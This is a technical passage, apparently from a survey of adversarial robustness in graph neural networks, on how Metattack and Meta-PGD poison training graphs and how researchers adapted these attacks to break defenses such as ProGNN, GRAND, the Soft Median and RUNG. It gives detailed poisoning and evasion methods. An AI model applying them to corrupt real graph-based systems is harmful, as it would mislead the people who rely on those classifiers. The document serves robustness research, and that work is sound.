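$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha g_0,\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha g_1$$

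Both $g_0$ and $g_1$ depend on the adjacency matrix $A$, and $g_1$ also depends on it through $\theta_1$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_2}\left[\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial A}+(I-\alpha H_1)\frac{\partial g_0}{\partial A}\right]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_1$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_1$. The term before the minus sign is the ordinary evasion gradient, with the trained weights held fixed. Inside the brackets, $\partial g_1/\partial A$ is the effect of an edge on the second training step. The last term is its effect on the first step, with a correction because a different $\theta_1$ also changes the step that follows.

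In the example above, the evasion gradient of the test paper's margin with respect to the new edge is zero, while the meta-gradient is −0.75. Like the evasion gradient, the meta-gradient is only a slope, and extrapolating from it to a full edge gives a margin of 0, but the margin actually falls to −0.47.

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, used the meta-gradient to build Metattack, the first poisoning attack on the overall accuracy of a node classifier. They treated the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting normally tuned to improve training, and tuned it to make training fail. The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so the most effective version starts by guessing them.

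1. Train a surrogate, the same linearized GCN that Nettack uses, on the clean graph and record its predictions for the unlabeled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train the surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabeled nodes, using the recorded predictions as labels, and differentiate it through all 100 steps.
4. Multiply each entry of the meta-gradient by $1-2A_{ij}$, as in FGA, to score every flip.
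5. Make the permitted flip with the highest score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% allows 399 flips, which means about 40,000 simulated training steps. The program must also store the weights from every step and a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

With those 399 flips, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version that kept only the evasion term of the meta-gradient reached 17.2%. A baseline that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them reached 18.0%, even though it used every node's true label. Metattack also mostly added edges between classes (71% of its changes), so this pattern can't explain its advantage over the baseline.

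Another test shows that Metattack does its damage during training. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and tested each set on both graphs. The weights from the clean graph classified 85% of the nodes correctly on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, so the poisoned graph was almost harmless as an evasion attack. The weights from the poisoned graph reached only 52%, even on the clean graph.

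Metattack as published is a static attack when used to test a defense, because it simulates training a linearized GCN. To make it adaptive, the attacker has to use the defended model and its training procedure in steps 2 and 3.

### Meta-PGD and the choice of optimizer

Metattack makes one whole flip at a time and undoes an earlier flip only if that has the highest score. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD, which combines the meta-gradient with PGD and gives every candidate flip a probability that can rise and fall.

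1. Start from a table of flip probabilities, if possible one based on a successful attack on another model.
2. Train the defended model from scratch on the graph with these fractional changes.
3. Compute the attack loss and differentiate it through training.
4. Take a gradient step on the probabilities and project them back to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then sample real graphs from the probabilities, as in PGD.

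A flip that looks useful early may become useless once other flips have changed the course of training. Meta-PGD can then lower that flip's probability to zero and use the budget for a better one. The number of training runs also depends on the number of rounds, not the budget.

Metattack was nearly always weaker when the unrolled model trained with Adam than with plain gradient descent (SGD), and with Adam it even fell behind evasion attacks transferred to poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues don't explain this, but Adam's formula suggests a reason. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. In the first step, this changes a weight by

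$$-\alpha\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. The change is almost exactly $\alpha$ in one direction or the other, however large $g$ is. If an edge makes $g$ a little larger, the step stays the same and the meta-gradient barely registers the edge. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $g=0.1$, the derivative of the step with respect to $g$ has a size of about $10^{-8}$. If $g$ is zero, it is a million. Later steps mix old and new gradients, so they carry more information, but the scaling still distorts it. With SGD the derivative is always $-\alpha$. Mujkanovic and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 1 for 100 steps.

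The success of transferred evasion attacks seems to conflict with the 2019 result, in which the evasion term alone had almost no effect. The results probably differ because the later attacks used PGD with margin losses, a much stronger evasion attack than greedy flips with cross-entropy.

### ProGNN

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, observed that Metattack quickly increases the rank of the adjacency matrix, enlarges its singular values and joins nodes with dissimilar features. Their defense, ProGNN, tries to reverse these changes. It learns a new adjacency matrix $S$, with edge weights between 0 and 1, by minimizing

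$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathcal L_s+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$$

The first term, a sum of squared differences, keeps $S$ close to the given graph. $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the edge weights, which favors a sparse graph. The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which favors a low rank. The smoothness term penalizes edges between nodes with different features,

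$$\mathcal L_s=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

and $\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$ is the usual training loss of a GCN that runs on $S$. The Greek letters set the strength of each term.

ProGNN alternates between updating the graph $S$ and training the GCN. To update $S$, it takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any negative result to zero. If the amount is 0.5, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0. It does the same to the individual edge weights, restores the symmetry of $S$ and clips its entries to the range from 0 to 1. Then it trains the GCN for a few steps on the new graph.

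Jin and colleagues tested ProGNN on graphs altered by Metattack, Nettack and random edges. The next table gives percentage accuracies on Cora after Metattack.

| Edges changed | GCN | ProGNN without smoothness term | ProGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

The 22-point lead in the last row is less impressive than it looks. A GCN that ignored the edges got 62.1%, so ProGNN beat it by less than eight points. Most of the lead at that budget also depended on the smoothness term, which makes ProGNN closely related to the similarity filters. The test was also static, and its perturbations came from the attack whose typical changes to the graph had inspired the defense.

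Developing an adaptive attack on ProGNN took more trial and error than theory. The first obstacle was that transferred PGD perturbations depended on the random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw a weaker dependence with the plain GCN, but it was especially strong for ProGNN after they tuned its settings. Running PGD on several models trained from different seeds recovered most of the lost attack strength.

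The nuclear norm makes ProGNN very slow to train, because every update of the graph needs a singular value decomposition, and training several models multiplies the time. It also isn't differentiable, which blocks the meta-gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore left the term out both when they trained the extra models and when they unrolled the training. Omitting it from the extra models did not weaken the attack. The final test used the complete defense, so the omission could not exaggerate the damage.

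PGD also sometimes failed to reach a high attack loss, and random restarts helped. Meta-PGD stalled soon after it began, so Mujkanovic and colleagues started it from a perturbation that Meta-PGD had already found for the GCN. They report that the attack needed all of these measures together. The resulting attack left ProGNN no more robust than the GCN on Cora ML.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a 2026 survey, still repeats the 2020 account of ProGNN. It presents ProGNN as the defense that learns a clean graph, on the grounds that adversarial edges disturb properties of real graphs.

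### GRAND

GRAND, short for graph random neural network, was primarily a method for learning from few labels. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, argued that it would also be robust because no node could come to depend on particular neighbors. In each round of training, GRAND sets all the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero, typically for half of them, and scales up the rest to compensate. It then averages the damaged features $\tilde X$ over neighborhoods of different sizes,

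$$\bar X=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k\tilde X$$

where $\hat A$ is the GCN's normalized adjacency matrix and $K$ is the largest number of steps along the edges. An MLP classifies the result.

GRAND does this several times per round, with different nodes missing each time, and adds a consistency loss that penalizes differences between the copies' predictions. Suppose two copies give a node the class probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.7, 0.3). GRAND sharpens this average by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Squaring gives about (0.84, 0.16). The loss is the mean squared distance of the copies from this target, here about 0.12, and nearly all of it comes from the second copy. The loss doesn't use labels, so every node in the graph contributes to it.

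Feng and colleagues tested GRAND's robustness with random edges and Metattack. After they added 10% random edges to Cora, accuracy fell by 7% for GRAND, 12% for a GCN, and 37% for GAT, a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbor. But random edges are a very weak attack, and Metattack was again static.

GRAND's randomness does not hinder an evasion attack, because the trained model uses all the features and gives the same output every time. It does complicate poisoning, because the meta-gradient becomes very noisy if different nodes go missing in each simulated training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in every iteration of Metattack and Meta-PGD. This is the opposite of what they did for ProGNN, and the resulting perturbation may work for only one sequence of missing nodes. To save memory, they also simulated training with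 one copy with missing nodes per round instead of several.

Even then, Meta-PGD got stuck at a low attack loss when it started from scratch. Starting from a perturbation taken from the GCN, which had been enough for ProGNN, did not produce a satisfactory attack, but starting from one taken from ProGNN did. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation. A failed attack may be due more to its starting point than to the model's robustness.

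GRAND kept its advantage over the GCN mainly on Citeseer, and the advantage was slight on Cora ML. Part of it may come from GRAND's higher accuracy without any attack, which in the original experiments exceeded a GCN's by 5.1 percentage points on Citeseer and 3.9 points on Cora. For poisoning, the attacker's shortcut of using a single copy may also have helped the defense. With one copy, the consistency loss has no differences between copies to penalize, so it only pushes the model toward confident predictions. The attack therefore simulated a different training process from the real one, and an attacker with enough memory for more copies might do better.

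### RGCN

In *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) represented each node by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. They expected attacked nodes to have large variances, so RGCN multiplies each feature by $e^{-\gamma\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is its variance and $\gamma$ a constant, before passing it to the neighbors. Mujkanovic and colleagues could attack RGCN directly, because all of this is differentiable and the gradient already accounts for the weighting. The weighting in the first layer can't react to the attack, because the variances there come from each node's own features and not from its edges. The only part Mujkanovic and colleagues had to change was the last layer, which takes the square root of the variance plus a tiny constant. A square root is very steep near zero. With the default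 constant of $10^{-8}$, its slope can reach 5,000, and unrolling the training multiplies many such slopes together. They raised the constant to $10^{-2}$, which limits the slope to 5.

### Attacking before and after training

The attacks so far change the graph either before training or after it. Someone who can edit a public graph, such as one built from social media, might do both. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) studies such an attacker, with a single budget for both stages. Its sequential attack uses half the budget for poisoning and half for evasion. Its joint attack runs a trial evasion attack inside every poisoning step and computes the poisoning loss on the resulting graph, so the poisoning is also chosen to make the later evasion attack more effective. Both attacks use PR-BCD to save memory.

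The next table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, with a total budget of 5% of the edges. For the combined attack, it shows the better of the two versions. The accuracies are lower than in most other studies partly because only 10% of the nodes were test nodes, so the attacker could concentrate the flips on them.

| Model and graph | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
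| GCN, Cora | 78 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| GCN, Cora, inductive | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| GCN, PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| GCN with Jaccard filter, PubMed | 77 | 41 | 11 | 2 |
| GAT, Cora | 69 | 22 | 48 | 29 |
| RGCN, Cora | 74 | 44 | 74 | 52 |
| RGCN, PubMed | 77 | 43 | 42 | 15 |

On PubMed, the combined attack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 3%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels. They used 20 labeled nodes per class, or 60 out of 19,717, while the budget allowed more than 2,200 flips. The attacker could therefore make over 36 flips for every labeled node and disrupt the flow of label information through the whole graph.

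The combined attack was always stronger than poisoning alone, but for GAT and RGCN on Cora it was weaker than evasion alone. This happened because the budget was fixed at an equal split between poisoning and evasion. The best possible combined attack would be at least as strong as evasion alone, since it could use its whole budget on evasion. Poisoning RGCN on Cora left accuracy at 74%, which also looks like a failure of the attack. In the 2022 re-evaluation, RGCN was slightly less robust than the GCN to adaptive poisoning on Cora ML, a closely related dataset.

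Poisoning did more harm than evasion to the GCN on PubMed, but not on Cora, and in the inductive setting evasion did far more harm. These figures contradict a common reason for studying poisoning alone. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), which tests GNNs that draw on large language models, concentrates on poisoning because it is "more damaging than evasion attacks".

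Researchers also use static attacks to test newer models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) examines language models that take a graph as part of their input. Its poisoning experiments take graphs that Nettack or Metattack altered using a linearized GCN, then retrain the component that translates the graph for the language model. If accuracy falls, the model is vulnerable, but a small drop would be little evidence that the model can withstand an attack that differentiates through that retraining.

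A certificate would avoid this uncertainty, but a certificate against poisoning must cover every model that training could produce from any permitted graph. Researchers are still working on this, most recently in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which considers attackers who can change training labels as well as edges.

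## Soft Median and RUNG: robust ways of averaging neighbors

The Soft Median and RUNG change how a node combines its neighbors' features, so that a few odd neighbors have little influence. Both draw on robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. Their designers also tested both methods by attacking them directly.

### From the mean to the Soft Median

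If the nodes in a neighborhood have the feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. An attacker who replaces the 5 with 100 raises the mean to 22 but leaves the median at 3. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of values that an attacker must replace to move it as far as they like. With five values, it is one fifth for the mean and three fifths for the median. As the number of values grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero and the median's approaches one half, the best possible.

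An exact median is awkward inside a neural network because it depends on sorting, which doesn't suit training by gradients. Geisler and colleagues therefore introduced the Soft Median, in the same 2021 paper as PR-BCD. It is a weighted average in which neighbors far from the median get little weight:

$$\mu=\sum_v s_v x_v,\qquad s_v=\frac{e^{-c_v/(T\sqrt d)}}{\sum_u e^{-c_u/(T\sqrt d)}},\qquad c_v=\lVert x_v-\bar x\rVert$$

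Here $\bar x$ is the per-feature median, $d$ is the number of features, and $T$ is the temperature. In a GNN, the layer also multiplies each $s_v$ by the edge weight and rescales the results so that the total weight stays the same.

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance from the median. As $T$ approaches zero, the Soft Median returns the neighbor closest to the median. As $T$ grows without limit, the Soft Median becomes the ordinary mean, and the layer becomes a GCN layer. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the Soft Median is 2.9 at $T=1$ and 11.0 at $T=100$.

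Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Median has the same breakdown point as the median at any finite temperature. But the breakdown point doesn't limit the damage from a neighbor that differs moderately, which is the most harmful kind. If the attacker raises the outlier from 100 to 10,000, the result at $T=100$ falls back to 2.5, because the outlier is now so far away that it gets almost no weight. Geisler and colleagues warn that a good breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness.

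The version that most later studies test is Soft-Median-GDC, where GDC stands for graph diffusion convolution. It first replaces the adjacency matrix with personalized PageRank scores:

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)\hat A\big)^{-1}$$

$\Pi_{uv}$ measures roughly how much time a random walker spends at node $v$ if it starts at $u$ and jumps back to $u$ with probability $\alpha$ at every step. Mujkanovic and colleagues used $\alpha=0.15$ and kept the 64 highest scores for each node. Diffusion presumably helps because nodes in Cora ML have only about four neighbors on average, and an attacker can easily shift a median of so few values.

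Most of the measured benefit came from the Soft Median rather than from diffusion. Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD to perturb 10% of Cora ML's edges in an attack on a GCN, then tested other models on the same perturbed graph. The GCN's accuracy was 64.5%. Diffusion with ordinary averaging reached 67.4%, and diffusion with the Soft Median reached 75.2%.

### Attacking the Soft Median

Geisler and colleagues also ran gradient attacks on the defended model. They concluded that the results supported the defense but also showed the importance of adapting the attack. Their largest tests used local PR-BCD attacks on PPRGo, the GNN for very large graphs, with and without the Soft Median. On ogbn-papers100M, with a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, the Soft Median cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to 30%. On ogbn-products, with a budget of half the target's edges, it cut the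 rate from 90% to 1%.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that they had to make several changes to attack Soft-Median-GDC with gradients. The model calculates the distance $c_v$ only for a node's existing neighbors, so a missing edge has no distance and the gradient for adding it is zero. During the attack, they changed the calculation so that $c$ contained each node's distance to every other node. This altered the values of $c$ but gave every candidate edge a nonzero gradient. They also switched off the rule that keeps only the 64 highest PageRank scores, and started PGD from a perturbation that had worked against a GCN. For poisoning, starting from the GCN perturbation was not enough, which was also true for GRAND, so they started from a ProGNN perturbation instead.

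In the global evasion tests on Cora ML, the Soft Median's RAUC was 19 points higher than the GCN's under attacks built for the GCN, but only 8 points higher under adaptive attacks. The lead disappeared under adaptive poisoning.

The local results for the Soft Median may overstate its robustness, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test it with greedy brute force, usually their strongest local attack. Recomputing the PageRank scores for every possible flip takes too long.

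The edges added in the attacks suggest that the Soft Median does constrain an attacker. They joined nodes of the same class more often than in attacks on the GCN, and in local attacks they also joined nodes with more similar features. Global attacks did not show this difference in features. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that this is because adding many edges changes what counts as an outlier.

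### A bias that grows with every bad edge

Hou, Feng and colleagues started from a similar observation in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023). They ran adaptive local attacks on the defenses from the 2022 re-evaluation and some newer ones. Only the Soft Median and two models from 2021, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, clearly beat the GCN. These three defenses had very similar accuracy at each budget, and all collapsed at large budgets.

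Hou and colleagues explain this by treating the layers of a GNN as steps toward minimizing

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho\!\left(\left\lVert\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert\right)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2$$

where $f_i$ is the representation of node $i$, $f_i^{(0)}$ is its value before any averaging, and $d_i$ is now the number of neighbors. The first term makes neighbors similar, and the second keeps each node close to its own features. The penalty $\rho$ determines how hard an edge pulls on its two nodes. With $\rho(y)=y^2$, the pull grows with the difference $y$, and the result is a kind of mean, as in a GCN. With $\rho(y)=y$, every edge pulls equally hard however large the difference is, and the result is a kind of median. Statisticians call this an $\ell_1$ penalty. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN minimize such a penalty explicitly, and Hou and colleagues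 argue that the Soft Median does so approximately.

An equal pull is better than one that grows with distance, but it still adds up. Each bad edge shifts the estimate a little further, and Hou and colleagues call this shift the estimation bias. Their remedy is the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which statisticians developed for a similar problem:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if } y<\gamma\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if } y\ge\gamma\end{cases}$$

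The pull of an edge is the slope of this function, $1-y/\gamma$, which falls to zero at $y=\gamma$. Beyond that point the penalty is constant, so the edge has no pull.

The next table shows the value that minimizes each penalty for the numbers 1 to 5 plus outliers of 100, with $\gamma=10$ for the MCP.

| Outliers added | Squared penalty (mean) | $\ell_1$ penalty (median) | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
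| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 39.4 | 4.5 | 3 |

With a fourth outlier, the value that minimizes the MCP jumps to 100. So the MCP removes the gradual bias, but the estimate can still fail suddenly. The advantage also depends on the outliers being far away, because a bad neighbor at a distance of 5 still pulls half as hard as it would under the $\ell_1$ penalty.

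The evidence that the three earlier models are alike is somewhat uneven. Hou and colleagues did not know how to attack ElasticGNN adaptively, so they tested it on the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had released. Its curve therefore comes from transfer attacks and is probably too high. In a separate test, attacks transferred between $\ell_1$ models were stronger than attacks from other sources, as the theory predicts, though TWIRLS was an exception.

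### RUNG

Hou and colleagues turned the MCP into a GNN layer called RUNG, for robust unbiased aggregation. An MLP first computes $f_i^{(0)}$ from each node's features. Ten layers then update every node by

$$f_i^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\hat A_{ij}f_j^{(k)}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}A_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},\qquad W_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\right)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the current difference between the two nodes, scaled as in the objective, and $W_{ii}=0$. (A version in the paper's appendix halves $W_{ij}$, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.) With $\gamma=3$, neighbors at distances of 0.5, 2 and 4 get weights of 1.67, 0.17 and 0. The denominator takes the place of a step size, and Hou and colleagues prove that no layer increases the objective.

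RUNG is therefore an edge filter like GNNGuard, but its cutoff follows from a penalty and its edge weights fall smoothly to zero. Its learned part comes before the averaging. When Hou and colleagues put the same edge weights into a GCN, which transforms the features again in every layer, accuracy on Cora ML after a 40% global attack was 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for RUNG. They found that the extra transformation changes the distances between nodes, so the second layer can let through an edge that the first removed.

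### Results under adaptive attack

Hou and colleagues attacked each model directly with PGD on Cora ML and Citeseer, using five random splits. The table gives percent accuracy on Cora ML. Global budgets are shares of all edges, and local budgets are relative to the target's number of neighbors. TWIRLS-T is a variant of TWIRLS that cuts off edges with large differences, and RUNG-$\ell_1$ is RUNG with the $\ell_1$ penalty.

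| Model | No attack | Global, 10% | Global, 40% | Local, 100% | Local, 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 48.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 72.9 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.8 | 73.2 | 60.8 | 54.7 | 40.7 |
| RUNG-$\ell_1$ | 85.8 | 74.3 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 65.1 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

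(The "no attack" column is for all test nodes. The local tests use a smaller set of targets, on which RUNG scored 84.0% before the attack, and its local results vary by about ten points between splits.)

Comparing RUNG with RUNG-$\ell_1$ is the most informative, because only the penalty differs. With a local budget of 200%, replacing the $\ell_1$ penalty with MCP raises accuracy from 14.0% to 69.3%. TWIRLS-T also does much better than TWIRLS, so a cutoff seems to help in more than one architecture.

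RUNG barely improves on the Soft Median at small budgets, as the column for a 10% global attack shows. At large budgets, it does about as well as an MLP, possibly because it cuts most of the attacker's edges, along with many real ones, and falls back on the node's own features through the $\lambda$ term. In practice, RUNG keeps the graph worth using at larger budgets than the Soft Median does. On Cora ML, the Soft Median falls below the MLP at a budget of about 27%, while RUNG is still level with it at 40%. On Citeseer, the Soft Median falls below the MLP at about 5% and RUNG at about 20%.

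The Soft Median's collapse may also have a simpler cause than accumulated bias. Its accuracy under local attack on Cora ML drops from 46.7% at a budget of 100% to 8.0% at 150%. The attacker's edges begin to outnumber the real ones in roughly this range, and a median can then fail even without accumulated bias.

RUNG also did well on ogbn-arxiv, where Hou and colleagues attacked the models with PR-BCD. With 10% of the edges changed, its accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 50.1% for the Soft Median and 41.8% for the GCN. With 1% changed, all the robust models were within half a percentage point of one another.

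### Could flat gradients explain RUNG's results?

An edge between nodes that differ by more than $\gamma$ has a weight of exactly zero, so PGD gets no gradient for it except through its effect on the neighbor counts. For Jaccard-GCN, a zero gradient was correct because a blocked edge stays blocked, but in RUNG, changes to other edges can alter a node's representation enough to unblock the edge.

Suppose $\gamma=3$ and $\lambda=0.11$, and ignore the scaling by neighbor counts. A target node has the value 0 and no neighbors, and the attacker wants to pull it toward a node with the value 4. A direct edge does nothing because the difference between the two values exceeds $\gamma$. If the attacker also adds an edge to a node with the value 2, the first layer moves the target to 1.2. The difference from the node with the value 4 is then 2.8, which is below $\gamma$, so the direct edge gains a small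 positive weight. PGD can find the direct edge once it has added the edge to the node with the value 2, but the gradient never reflects that adding this edge would make the direct edge useful.

Hou and colleagues describe running ordinary PGD on the complete model with the cutoff in place, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues switched off such thresholds while they searched. The weight $1/y_{ij}$ is also very steep when two nodes are nearly identical, which can make gradients unstable over ten layers. For both reasons, the attack on RUNG could be weaker than the attacks on the $\ell_1$ models, which have no cutoff.

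Hou and colleagues also attacked each of the other models and transferred the perturbations to RUNG. If flat gradients had severely weakened the direct attack, one of the transferred attacks might well have beaten it, but all of them were weaker. This check is useful because the source models included $\ell_1$ models, but it is not decisive, since an attack on a model without a cutoff will use much of its budget on edges that RUNG removes.

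With $\gamma$ near 0.5 instead of 3, RUNG kept more than 70% accuracy on Cora after changes to over half of the edges, which is better than an MLP. This could mean that RUNG can use the graph safely even under very strong attacks, as Hou and colleagues conclude, or that the attack failed because a smaller $\gamma$ leaves more candidate edges without a gradient.

The poisoning results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. RUNG kept 64.6% accuracy on Cora ML at a budget of 40%, but the attack in the paper's appendix holds the trained weights fixed, as an evasion attack does. The GCN's accuracies on Cora ML under poisoning and evasion are within half a point of each other at every budget. Hou and colleagues probably retrained the models on graphs from evasion attacks, and a meta-gradient attack on RUNG could do more damage.

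In their last test, an attacker added 100 new nodes to Citeseer instead of changing edges between existing ones. RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%, which was better than the Soft Median's 38.9% but well below the roughly 68% that an MLP reaches on Citeseer in the other tests. RUNG can therefore do worse than an MLP, and an attacker who can create nodes can get harmful edges past the cutoff.

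A stronger test would score every perturbed graph on the full RUNG model but compute the gradient with a softer cutoff. Another option would be the evolutionary search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, which uses no gradients.

Later papers have mostly used RUNG as a baseline. *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) reports 75.5% accuracy for RUNG and 80.6% for its own model on Cora after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. It describes its model as resilient to adaptive attacks, but Metattack as published is adapted only to a linearized GCN. The paper also reports 55.3% for an ordinary GCN, far below the 76.6% that Jin and colleagues measured in 2020 with the same attack and budget.

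In 2026, Ngo and colleagues found RUNG to be the best defense on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. With one change per target after training, no attack made RUNG misclassify more than 2.7% of the targets, while the GCN's error rate reached 70%. All these attacks used fixed surrogates. A low error rate in this test can also mean that the model has stopped using the graph. GNNGuard, for example, deleted every edge in Chameleon and had an error rate of zero.

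## Adversarial training and the error of testing on the training graph

Adversarial training changes the data a model learns from and can leave its architecture unchanged. At every training step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked graph. No other defense has held up as well for images, and early studies reported gains for GNNs too. But most of those gains came from testing the models on nodes that had been in the graph during training.

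### The defender's problem

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A'\in\mathcal B(A)}\ \sum_{i\ \text{labeled}}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

$\mathcal B(A)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can reach within the budget. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the model with its current weights $\theta$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve this exactly for a real graph, so in practice the defender alternates between two steps:

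1. Attack the current model, for example with PGD, to get a perturbed graph $A'$.
2. Take one training step on $A'$, then discard it and attack the updated model.

The attack in step 1 has to be adaptive because the worst graph depends on the weights. If the defender computed one perturbed graph on an undefended GCN and used it throughout training, the model could learn to cope with those edges and stay vulnerable to all others, like a filter designed around Nettack. A weak attack causes a similar problem even if the defender repeats it at every step, because weights that merely make the attack fail lower the training loss just as well as weights that make the model robust.

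Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, note that repeating an attack of $k$ gradient steps at every training step multiplies the computation per step by $k$. They avoid this for changes to node features by deriving a formula for the worst perturbation of a linearized GCN. This perturbation shifts all nodes' features along a single direction, which depends on the current weights, and shifts well-connected nodes further. The formula does not cover changes to edges, so the defender still has to search for the worst ones.

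### The gains reported in 2019

Xu and colleagues used their PGD attack for adversarial training in the 2019 paper that introduced it. They ran 20 attack steps before each of 1,000 weight updates, while ordinary training needed only 200 updates. With 5% of the edges changed, adversarial training lowered the GCN's error rate from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed.

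On Cora, however, the protection depended on the attacker's budget. When the attacker could change 10% of the edges instead of 5%, the model trained at 5% had an error rate of 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for the undefended GCN. The model trained at 20% did worse than the one trained at 5% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges, with an error rate of 26.5%.

In *GraphDefense*, Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019) pointed out that adversarial training faces a difficulty on graphs that it doesn't face with image classifiers, because only a few nodes have labels. Attacking those nodes has little effect on a test node four steps away, which is out of reach for a two-layer GCN. They therefore used an ordinary GCN to predict labels for the unlabeled nodes and included these pseudo-labels in the training loss. They also let the attack used in training give edges fractional or negative weights.

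They then attacked groups of 100 nodes on Cora, changing 100 edges per group. The undefended GCN classified 40.8% of the nodes correctly and GraphDefense 69.2%. On Citeseer, with 70 changed edges, the figures were 39.6% and 62.8%.

These results are weaker evidence for adversarial training than they look, because the pseudo-labels cover the test nodes as well and come from a model that has seen the clean graph.

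### A model that remembers the clean graph

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed how much this matters by constructing a model that passes every transductive evasion test. Take any trained GNN $f$ and store the clean adjacency matrix $A$ next to it. Whatever graph $A'$ arrives at test time, the new model $\tilde f$ ignores it and uses the stored one:

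$$\tilde f(A',X)=f(A,X)$$

If an attacker joins papers 1 and 3 in the earlier example, $\tilde f$ still computes a margin of 1.5 for paper 1, because it never looks at the new edge. Write $L$ for the error rate on the clean graph and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the error rate under the worst permitted attack. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)=L(\tilde f)=L(f)$$

so the model is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy.

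$\tilde f$ also solves the min-max problem when we measure loss by errors on the test nodes. An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so $L_{\text{adv}}(g)\ge L(g)$ for any model $g$. If $f$ has the lowest clean error of all the models considered, none of them can have a lower adversarial error than $\tilde f$.

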